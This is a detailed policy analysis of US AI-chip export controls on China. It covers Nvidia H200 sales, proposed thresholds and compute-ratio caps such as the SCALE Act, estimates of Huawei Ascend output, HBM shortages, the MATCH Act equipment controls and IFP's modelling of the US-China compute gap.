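A company does most of the work of switching from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN only once, and ITIF warns that developers who have switched may not want to switch back. This is the most persuasive argument for selling. An embargo would force all of China's leading developers to switch at about the same time. CANN would then gain the users, libraries and familiarity that now favour CUDA, and Washington couldn't easily reverse that by resuming sales.

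Switching from CUDA to Huawei's chips is getting easier, though. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes Huawei's work on software that would translate CUDA programs to run on its Ascend chips. Huawei took a similar approach with its phones, letting them run Android apps while developers wrote new ones for its own system, HarmonyOS, and then dropping Android compatibility in 2024. Rhodium considers the technical problems of translating CUDA substantial. But most of the work of switching is programming, and AI models that write code are probably reducing the time it takes.

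### Would China let itself become dependent?

A customer becomes dependent on a supplier only if it expects supplies to continue. Chinese companies have little reason to expect that. Washington let them buy the H800 and then banned it, and did the same with the H20 before allowing sales again. ITIF complains that such reversals push customers towards Chinese suppliers, which suggests that a threshold has to be stable to work as its supporters intend.

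The administration has also treated chips as something to trade. Lutnick suggested that allowing H20 sales again was a concession for rare earth magnets, although the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the Senate there would be no such deal. Rhodium separates these bargaining controls from "foundational" ones, such as the limits on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to hold China back permanently. If the limit on AI chips depends on trade talks, Chinese developers cannot safely plan around it.

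Rhodium also objects that any limit that rises with Chinese capability would encourage the investment in Chinese chips that it is designed to discourage. If Washington relaxes its controls whenever Huawei improves, Beijing gets both a better Chinese chip and permission to buy a better American one by supporting Huawei.

Beijing's behaviour so far fits this pessimism. According to Tom's Hardware, officials told technology companies to stop ordering the H20 after Lutnick's remark about addiction, which Chinese leaders reportedly found insulting. Rhodium notes that the government's 2024 energy-efficiency rules already technically barred new H20 installations, whether or not anyone enforced them. Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Sacks himself doubted that the plan was working. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing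 US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

Some H200s reached Chinese buyers in 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Washington approved ten Chinese companies as customers, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in recent months. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The dependence strategy has therefore never been properly tested, partly because the Chinese government didn't cooperate.

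ITIF draws the opposite lesson from these refusals. It argues that Beijing rejected the H20 to keep the market for its own chipmakers, which the American ban had already been doing for it. The inference is reasonable, since a government that blocks chips its own developers want must see some harm in buying them. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, as McGuire suggested. In either case, Washington alone can't make China dependent on American chips. ITIF would make access for US chipmakers a goal of trade negotiations, but this amounts to asking Beijing to agree to become dependent.

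Beijing could also let the chips in on terms that defeat the purpose of selling them. Phillips-Robins (2025) expected in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the Chinese government would make companies keep using Huawei's products and let them buy foreign chips only for what Huawei couldn't supply. Nvidia would then add to China's computing power without taking any business from Huawei.

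### A limit that follows American progress

A limit that rose as the best chips improved would bring back the approach Sullivan abandoned in 2022, of keeping the US a generation or two ahead. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a report that the administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. The January 2026 rule set fixed limits instead.

Lutnick described two different limits on chip sales to China in the same interview. He said China would get Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, a limit that depends on what Nvidia makes. He also said the United States should keep one step ahead of what the Chinese can build, a limit that depends on what Huawei makes. The two limits could allow the same chip in one year and very different chips a few years later.

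McGuire's complaint about a fixed delay applies to any limit tied to Nvidia's best chip, because that limit would rise even if Huawei made no progress. Feith told senators in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. By those figures, if Washington always allowed chips half as powerful as Nvidia's best, Chinese companies could now buy chips 2.5 to 4 times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that multiple could reach 8.5 by 2027.

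Someone who wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips could welcome a wider gap between Nvidia's export chips and Huawei's, because developers would lose more by leaving Nvidia. But Chinese AI labs would gain just as much from using the better chips. In his August 2025 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar argued that selling China chips even moderately better than those it can make would directly undermine the American companies that build AI models and rent out computing power. A lagging threshold protects Nvidia's position in China partly by putting its American customers at a disadvantage.

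ITIF replies that the H200 would make little difference because China doesn't need it. It says China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, compared with 44% for the United States, and a surplus of computing power after a building boom. Those shares probably include data centres of every kind, since Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. ITIF also says Chinese companies strongly want H200s, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus unless the idle capacity is of little use for AI.

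ITIF has a better point about Huawei's large systems. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and its CloudMatrix combines 384 Ascend 910C chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwells. Comparing single chips therefore understates how well Huawei can compete for an individual customer. But each CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system, and Huawei is short of chips.

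### Two rules instead of one

Neither of Lutnick's yardsticks limits how many chips China can buy. Huang comes close to acknowledging that quantity matters too. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A US advantage of 1.1 to 1 would meet that standard, but a compute ratio cap requires a much larger one.

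Phillips-Robins and Tan propose combining two rules. The first would allow exports of chips that match the latest ones widely available from Chinese makers. Prototypes wouldn't count, so China couldn't raise the limit by building a few advanced chips. The second would cap sales so that total US computing power stays about eight or nine times China's. They estimate that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, which leaves room for substantial sales.

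Supporters of a matching rule would let China buy US chips only as good as those it can buy at home. They reject a limit tied to the best US chips because it would give China the benefit of American progress. By their figures, Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei forecast that it would not match the H200 until late 2027, according to Phillips-Robins. A matching rule would give Chinese buyers more chips and access to Nvidia's CUDA software, but no better chips. It would keep most of the case for making China dependent on US technology while giving up less, because CUDA would still give Chinese developers a reason to choose Nvidia over an equally fast Huawei chip.

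Moolenaar had proposed a similar design earlier. In July 2025 he proposed only a limit on chip quality, set slightly above what China could make. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) quotes him as saying this would let US companies "retain market share, shape software ecosystems and set global AI norms". A month later he added a limit on quantity, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". Under that limit, China's total computing power, from both domestic and imported chips, could not exceed 10% of America's.

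In April 2026 he turned the idea into a bill, the SCALE Act, with a far lower cap (U.S. House of Representatives, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, 2026).

| Proposal | Limit on each chip | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Half of what the exporter ships of the same product for US use |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Level with China's latest widely available chips | US total stays about 8 or 9 times China's |
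| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | Slightly better than the best chip China makes at commercial scale | China's total stays within 10% of the US total |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | At most 110% of the best Chinese chip that could meet a quarter of Chinese demand | Presumption of denial above 5% of the US total |

#### How strict is the SCALE Act?

*Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) presents the bill as a way for US companies to keep competing where it is safe. As written, the bill would probably work as a full embargo for now.

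If America has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, China has about 8% to 11% of America's total, already well above the 5% cap. The bill's count would be higher because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the hardware of Russia, Iran and other adversaries. Commerce would therefore begin with a presumption of denial and keep it until the American lead had roughly doubled.

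The limit on quality would be nearly as hard to satisfy. Commerce must deny every application if no single Chinese chip is produced in large enough numbers to meet a quarter of demand. Only chips fabricated in mainland China count. The 910C may not pass, because Huawei relied on processors it obtained illegally from Taiwan, according to a December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

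Even if the 910C did pass, Nvidia would have little to sell. The comparison by Phillips-Robins and Tan implies that the 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and memory bandwidth of about 3,200 gigabytes a second. Adding 10% gives limits of about 13,200 and 3,500. The H200 exceeds both, and the H20, at 4,000 gigabytes a second, exceeds the bandwidth limit. Nvidia could design a new chip to fit, but the bill would also cap exports of any chip at half its American sales, so Nvidia would have to find American buyers for a chip it had made only as good as Huawei's.

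The Carnegie proposal has a milder form of this problem. It would also exclude the H200, and the January rule doesn't allow Nvidia to sell a new model made just for China. Officials would have to drop that restriction for the matching rule to work.

### Counting China's chips

To apply a ratio, officials would have to estimate China's total computing power from its existing stock, its factories' output, its legal imports, its smuggled chips and how long each kind of chip lasts. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that experts disagree sharply about some of these. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Rhodium attributes part of the disagreement to the processors from Taiwan, which only some estimates include.

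These errors are large compared with the sales in question. If the disputed 600,000 chips from one year of Huawei's output were all 910Cs, they would have the computing power of about 450,000 H200s. That is more than the couple of hundred thousand H200s that Phillips-Robins thought the United States could sell while keeping a heavy advantage. Moolenaar's original 10% cap also falls inside the range of current estimates, so officials couldn't tell whether China was above or below it.

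Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate China's capacity once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one wrong figure would lead officials to wrongly approve or block a year's worth of orders. They would combine intelligence with industry sources, and they think officials can estimate the smuggling rate and the lifespan of chips with at least some confidence. Commerce could reduce the damage from a bad estimate by approving exports in small batches. Phillips-Robins notes that a licence can specify the number of chips and an expiry date, and that officials can revoke it. After Trump promised the Gulf states millions of advanced chips in May 2025, the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000.

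Some error will remain, so Phillips-Robins and Tan ask policymakers to decide which mistake they fear more. Those who worry more about underestimating China and selling it too much should choose a conservative ratio, while those who worry more about hurting American companies for no gain in security should allow more sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan don't choose outright, but a target of eight or nine to one, slightly below the present ratio, leans towards selling.

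Their own evidence favours more caution. They note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rules tightened in 2023. Officials who sell too little this year can approve more next year, but they can't recall chips such as the H200 once shipped, and those chips stay in use for years. Supporters of keeping China dependent on American chips would reply that a developer lost to Huawei is also hard to win back. It is, though a lab can learn to use chips from several makers.

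### A cap leaves less room as Huawei grows

A fixed ratio also shares a weakness with the lagging threshold. If American companies triple their computing power, China's permitted total triples too, even if Chinese factories produce nothing more. This is acceptable to people who care about relative position, because America's proportional lead stays the same. A fixed ratio offers much less to people who fear what China could do with a given amount of computing power, regardless of how much the United States has.

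The cap is also hard to reconcile with the dependence argument. China's own chips count towards its total, so Nvidia's quota shrinks as Huawei's output rises, unless US computing power grows fast enough to compensate. Yet supporters of dependence want Nvidia to compete against a growing Huawei. The SCALE Act's statement of policy calls for "crowding out" Chinese hardware with American hardware, but under its 5% cap American companies could not sell nearly enough to do that.

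Most supporters of chip sales also want controls on chipmaking equipment, which could ease the conflict by keeping Huawei's output low. ITIF says it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish", and Phillips-Robins would bar China from buying any of ASML's immersion lithography machines. Chip sales make such controls harder to arrange, because Washington has asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up business in China for common security. Phillips-Robins expects those governments to ask why they should keep doing so while Nvidia sells H200s there.

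## How many AI chips China can make

Both sides' forecasts depend on how many AI chips Chinese factories can make. If output is about to rise sharply, American sales will matter less to Chinese developers, and Huawei will be a more serious rival abroad. Published estimates vary widely, though much of the variation comes from people counting different things.

### From design to finished chip

Huawei designs its Ascend processors. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of processor dies. Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant mounts it beside the dies on a shared base.

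China has the least trouble with chip design. McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, recalled that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. The US government then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by McGuire's account Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, thinks China still lags in design as well, but its bigger problems start with manufacturing.

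Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's main difficulty is lithography, the step that uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The best machines, which only ASML makes and China can't buy, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these are immersion machines, which shine the light through a layer of water to print finer detail.

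Even so, the finest lines on a modern chip are too close together for a single exposure, so SMIC prints them in several passes. The extra passes take machine time, so SMIC gets fewer wafers out of each machine. Each pass also has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work. SMIC makes Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, on a 7-nanometre-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Nvidia's last chip of that class was the A100, from 2020.

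The share of dies that work, or yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a die of any size. In the simplest textbook model,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.2, 82% of phone chips measuring 1 square centimetre would work, but only 30% of AI dies measuring 6. If D doubled to 0.4, the phone chips would fall to 67% and the AI dies to 9%. (Designers can soften this by switching off the faulty parts of a large die and selling the rest.) A foundry can therefore be good enough to supply Huawei's phones and still waste most of the AI dies it prints.

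Outsiders don't know SMIC's yields, so McGuire gave ChinaTalk two guesses. In the generous one, 30% of dies work, 75% of those survive packaging, and half of the 7-nanometre wafers go to AI chips, with the rest going to phones and other products. In the harsher one, those figures are 10%, 50% and 25%. His arithmetic implies about 80 dies per wafer.

Chinese factories made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. A generous guess is that this would yield about 3.2 million packaged dies a year, and a harsher guess is 360,000. This ninefold range is too wide to work out Huawei's production from the wafer count.

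### The tightest stage sets the total

A finished chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging, so a shortage of any one of them holds up the whole chip. Suppose that in one year China has:

- 1.5 million working dies, enough for 750,000 chips that use two each
- enough HBM for 250,000 chips
- packaging capacity for 500,000 chips

China makes 250,000 AI chips, limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If SMIC doubles the number of dies it makes, output stays the same and the extra dies go into storage. If China doubles its HBM supply instead, output rises to 500,000, at which point packaging also limits production.

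The example's figures for dies and memory are close to SemiAnalysis's estimates for Huawei in 2025. McGuire reports those estimates as up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. More money would have increased the number of finished chips only if it bought more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the US government has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024.

### Counting Huawei's chips

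| Year | Estimate | Whose estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | AI chips |
| 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | SemiAnalysis, as McGuire reports it | Finished chips, given the HBM shortage |
| 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | AI chips |
| 2025 | About 800,000 | SemiAnalysis, as Phillips-Robins and Tan report it | Ascend chips |
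| 2025 | About 750,000 | Implied by the Wall Street Journal, July 2026 | All Huawei AI chips |
| 2026 | 600,000 | Bloomberg in 2025, as McGuire told ChinaTalk | Ascend chips |
| 2026 | About 750,000 | Tom's Hardware, May 2026 | The Ascend 950PR only |
| 2026 | About 1.5 million | Wall Street Journal, July 2026 | All Huawei AI chips |

The two latest figures for 2026 cover different sets of chips. Huawei's target of about 750,000 is for the new Ascend 950 alone, while the 1.5 million figure also includes its other chips, presumably mostly the older 910C. Bresnick puts Huawei's output at under 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce, but that comparison includes only the 950s. It leaves out half of Huawei's chips and probably more than half of their computing power, because a 910C is faster on paper than a 950.

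The figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a SemiAnalysis estimate of 800,000 chips, while McGuire cites the same firm for no more than 300,000 and uses 800,000 only as his own deliberately high assumption. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 million dies would yield 750,000 two-die chips if Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory, so the two accounts may differ mainly in how much of that memory they assume Huawei had stockpiled.

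A rough check against Huawei's revenue suggests that the government's estimate of 200,000 chips is too low, even if some of that revenue came from servers and networking equipment. Huawei took in $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The 910C cost about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) at the start of 2026, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*, which cites Reuters. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 560,000 chips. If Huawei had sold only 200,000, it would have had to take in an average of $37,500 per chip.

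Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip sales for 2026. At January prices, and with sales split evenly between the 910C and the cheaper 950PR, that would pay for about 1.1 million chips. The most plausible estimate is somewhat over half a million chips in 2025 and between 1 million and 1.5 million in 2026.

Many of those chips probably contain the dies that Huawei obtained illegally from Taiwan. McGuire says TSMC made nearly 3 million of these dies in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. If Huawei sold 750,000 chips in 2025 and 750,000 older ones in 2026, the Taiwanese dies could have covered nearly all of them. Some of the dies went into earlier products, so SMIC probably made part of the total. But the estimates for both years overstate how many chips China could have made without the Taiwanese dies. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output will depend on how many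 newer dies SMIC can make.

### What Huawei has shipped and what it has announced

Huawei now makes each generation of its AI chips in two versions. The PR chips are for prefill, the part of inference in which a model processes the user's whole prompt at once. Prefill needs arithmetic speed more than fast memory. The DT chips are for training and for decoding, the part of inference in which the model generates its answer.

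The specifications for Huawei's chips in the table below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The TPP figures for the newer Ascends and Rubin are for 8-bit arithmetic. The last column gives the number of chips in the largest tightly linked system.

| Chip | Status in December 2026 | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips in one system |
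|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Shipping | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | 384 |
| Ascend 950PR | Shipping | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | Due this quarter | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1,024 shown, 8,192 announced |
| Ascend 960DT | Announced for early 2027 | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 4,096 announced |
| Ascend 960PR | Announced for the third quarter of 2027 | 16,000 | 192 | 2.4 | – |
| Ascend 970 | Announced for 2028 | 28,800 | 288 | 14.4 | – |
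| Ascend 980 | Announced for 2029, figures preliminary | 57,600 | 384 | 38.4 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | Shipping | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Shipping | 36,000 | 192 | 8 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | On sale | 140,000 | 288 | about 22 | 72 |

Every AI chip Huawei sells is slower than the H200. The 950, for example, has half the H200's TPP. The gap may be wider in practice than the specifications suggest. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, which has the same TPP as the H200.

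McGuire took the drop in performance from the 910C to the 950 as a sign that SMIC was struggling. He also gave ChinaTalk a more innocent explanation, that Huawei may have gone from two dies per chip to one. In that case each die has become about a third faster, which is what matters when wafers are scarce. Because the 950 is slower than the 910C, Huawei could double the number of chips it makes in 2026 without doubling their total computing power. If it made 750,000 910Cs in 2025 and 750,000 of each chip in 2026, the total would rise by about two-thirds, to the equivalent of roughly 950,000 H200s on paper.

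The Ascend 960DT should match the H200 in TPP and have twice its memory bandwidth. It would have slightly more bandwidth than the B200 but less than half the TPP. Huawei has doubled the 960PR's planned speed on 4-bit numbers, so the US formula would give that chip a TPP of 32,000 in that format, close to the B200's. But its memory bandwidth would be less than a third of the B200's.

Huawei is much further from matching Nvidia's Rubin. Even the Ascend 980 would have only about 40% of Rubin's speed on 8-bit numbers, although Inc. Russia calculates that its memory bandwidth would be almost 75% higher. The 980 is due in 2029, and Nvidia will have newer chips by then.

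Huawei announced in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) that the 960DT would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. If Huawei keeps to that date, McGuire's description of a stalled company will look too strong. His point about quantity would still stand, because a launch date doesn't indicate how many chips customers can buy.

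Huawei has also forecast that by 2031 it will match the performance of 1.4-nanometre chips without advanced lithography, as Cumhuriyet's *Huawei, yeni mikroçip ve altyapı sistemini tanıttı* reports. It would fold circuits so that signals travel shorter distances, instead of making the circuits smaller. Huawei announced the technique for phones first and has yet to ship an AI chip that shows such a gain.

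#### Clusters

Customers have deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that the systems went to more than 370 customers, but that Huawei gave no breakdown. If every system had the full 384 chips, 1,000 systems would hold 384,000, a plausible total given the production estimates.

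The next system, the Atlas 950, shows why announcements should be considered separately from deliveries. Huawei announced it in 2025 with up to 8,192 chips, and in July 2026 displayed one with 1,024. By September, Huawei said the Atlas 950 was in large-scale commercial use, although the 950DT, the chip in the announced design, wasn't due until the fourth quarter. Some customers may have received smaller systems or ones built with the 950PR. DeepSeek expected its first Huawei training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

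TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960* dates the Atlas 960E to the third quarter of 2027. The system would link 4,096 chips and, on 8-bit arithmetic, equal about 470 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or six and a half of its 72-chip systems. Huawei argues that large systems also waste less time. In its own simulation, a cluster of 100,000 chips used its processors 2.75 times as efficiently when it consisted of systems of about 4,000 chips instead of ordinary eight-chip servers.

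McGuire argues that Huawei would be limited by how many systems it can build, even if it could link its chips with no loss. Even on his high production assumptions, Huawei could make only about 600 full-size Atlas 950s by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 of its own systems.

### Memory in 2026

Processor dies were once the obvious limit on Huawei's AI chip output, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may now limit it more. HBM is hard to make because thousands of vertical wires must connect its layers through the silicon, and one bad layer can make the whole stack unusable. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being good, about two-thirds of the stacks work.

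CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has tested HBM3, the type that Nvidia's H100 uses, and planned to start producing it in 2026, but it seems to have made little progress. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

Huawei is nevertheless shipping chips with what it calls its own HBM. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses the faster HiZQ 2.0, but Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes either, or where. To build 750,000 chips with 128 gigabytes each, it would need 96 million gigabytes. Either a Chinese factory is producing far more than outsiders can see, or much of this memory is foreign. CNews reports that a Reuters source said Chinese companies have been buying HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron through the grey market, which gives the second explanation some support.

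Because of the shortage, Chinese makers were charging 20% to 50% more for current and forthcoming AI chips in September 2026 than two months earlier. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. Its 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and its 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

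The 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR, although the two have the same arithmetic speed. Their specifications differ mainly in memory, with the DT having slightly more capacity and two and a half times the bandwidth. Most of the extra 170,000 yuan therefore probably pays for fast memory.

If that is right, the 960DT won't relieve the shortage. It is twice as fast as the 950DT but also needs twice as much memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 144. With a fixed supply of HBM, Huawei could build only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, and their total computing power would be the same.

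### Equipment controls and the MATCH Act

Controls on chipmaking equipment affect Chinese production more directly than any limit on Nvidia's sales, because a lithography machine increases the number of chips China can make each year for as long as it runs, while a sale of American chips adds to China's stock only once.

Those controls have gaps. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington hasn't substantively updated them since December 2024. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service machines in China's advanced factories, including models they can no longer sell there. The Netherlands requires licences for only some models of immersion DUV machine. American rules also apply mainly to individual plants. Lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy tools for an older plant and later move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan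 Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill, would close these gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also name five companies in law: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC and the foundry Hua Hong. Commerce would by default deny licences for equipment, spare parts and servicing at any of their plants, including plants owned by subsidiaries they set up later. Because the list includes CXMT, the Act would restrict production of HBM as well as processors.

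Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that negotiations with allies would have a deadline of 150 days after the bill's enactment, which could be extended by up to 90 days. If talks failed and further delay would materially harm national security, Commerce would have to apply the restrictions to foreign companies. A law signed at the end of December 2026 would therefore take full effect between late May and late August 2027, and Chinese companies could keep ordering in the meantime. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill.

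Analysts at Bernstein, a research firm, judged that the version of the MATCH Act introduced in April could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level and make existing machines almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Chinese chipmakers plan to go from 30,000 advanced wafers a month to more than 500,000 by 2030. That would be about 6 million a year, a third of the 17 million that McGuire gives for TSMC's entire output. They can't come close to that target without new immersion machines, and China has no confirmed domestic equivalent in volume production.

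A freeze on wafers wouldn't stop China from making more AI chips, though. Chinese companies have already bought many DUV machines and may not be using all of them yet. SMIC could also switch some wafers from phone chips to AI chips. And if its yield on AI dies is as low as 10%, raising it to 30% would triple output without new machines, provided Huawei could get enough memory.

The servicing restriction could do more damage, because chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers, parts and software updates to keep machines running and improve their performance. Without them, yields might fall instead of rising. This part also depends most on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese development of rival tools.

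Beijing has told chip factories to get half of their tools from Chinese makers, according to Bresnick. EUV machines are the hardest tools to replace, and analysts cited by World Journal expect China to need at least ten years to match existing ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic about chips overall. He told investors that factory capacity would be the main limit on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, and that the shortage would probably ease considerably in about five years. If the Dutch and Japanese enforced an equipment ban, the shortage would probably last longer.

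## How much computing power each policy would give China

On the estimates above, Huawei's 2026 chips will have about as much computing power on paper as 950,000 H200s. How much American sales would add to that has been disputed since December 2025. Published figures for the US advantage range from 49:1 to nearly equal, in large part because authors count different things.

Some estimates count the chips made in a single year, while others count all the chips still in use, called the installed stock. A sale looks much bigger by the yearly measure. If China has 10 units of computing power and makes 3 more this year, importing another 3 doubles the year's additions but raises the stock by less than a quarter, from 13 to 16.

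AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it also counts as one H100-equivalent.

H100-equivalents measure computing power for training better than for inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at about 1.5 million chips, equal to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips would equal about 1.25 million H200s. Totals in H100-equivalents therefore understate what a low threshold like the one from 2023 to 2025 gave China.

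### The Institute for Progress model

IFP published its forecast in December 2025, just before news of the H200 decision. It compared the computing power that the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026, with and without sales of the H200. It ran nine export scenarios, reusing most of the assumptions from its earlier study of Blackwell sales. The main inputs were:

- Chinese buyers spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells, but get only 70% of the computing power, because H200s are worse value for training.
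- The Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- Some Blackwell chips reach China through smuggling.
- In some scenarios chip supply can't expand, so H200s for China take memory, packaging and factory capacity from Blackwells for the United States and its allies.

Using wafers for Hoppers instead of Blackwells reduces the total computing power produced, because a wafer of Blackwells yields more than a wafer of Hoppers. IFP thought Nvidia would switch only some of its wafers, since it probably also earns more on each Blackwell wafer.

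| Scenario for 2026 chips | US advantage, 8-bit arithmetic | US advantage, 4-bit arithmetic where chips allow it |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, lowest Chinese gain | 4.0 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, highest Chinese gain | 1.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

IFP's summary gives the range with unrestricted sales as 6.7 to 1.2, which joins the two columns and differs slightly at the bottom. (One sentence in its results describes the 4.0 to 1.3 range as including 4-bit arithmetic, but the numbers make sense only the other way round.)

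The top row isn't quite comparable with the two export scenarios because it excludes smuggling and they include it. Part of the fall in the US advantage from 21:1 to 4:1 therefore isn't due to legal sales. Working backwards from the results suggests that smuggled Blackwells make up about a fifth of China's new computing power in the middle row. With the same smuggling and no legal sales, the US advantage would be roughly 10:1. H200 sales would then account for the fall from 10:1 to 4:1, which is still large.

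IFP's earlier study found that selling the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell, would reduce the US advantage to less than 4 to 1, and that China would have a 1.1 to 1 advantage if every US chip company sold comparable products aggressively. The study measured chips by TPP, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with either column. But at 8 bits, unrestricted H200 sales would help China almost as much as B30A sales. By this model, the number of chips sold matters at least as much as whether they are the latest generation.

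#### Why the number format matters so much

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic more than doubles the US advantage in the top row with the same number of chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips run three times as fast, while its Hopper chips and Huawei's current chips run no faster.

IFP expected 63% of American computing power made in 2026 to come from Nvidia chips that support 4-bit arithmetic. It also counted half of Google's share, another 7%, because Google's chips can use 4-bit numbers for inference but not for training. Counting that 70% at its faster 4-bit speed and leaving the other 30% unchanged multiplies the American total by about 2.3, which raises the American lead over China from 21 times to about 49 times. The lead grows less with H200 sales, because China's smuggled Blackwells are also faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

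The 8-bit column was the better guide to training when IFP wrote, because frontier companies weren't yet known to train at full 4-bit speed. Even 8-bit training was fairly new, and Google and Anthropic relied on chips that couldn't train in 4 bits.

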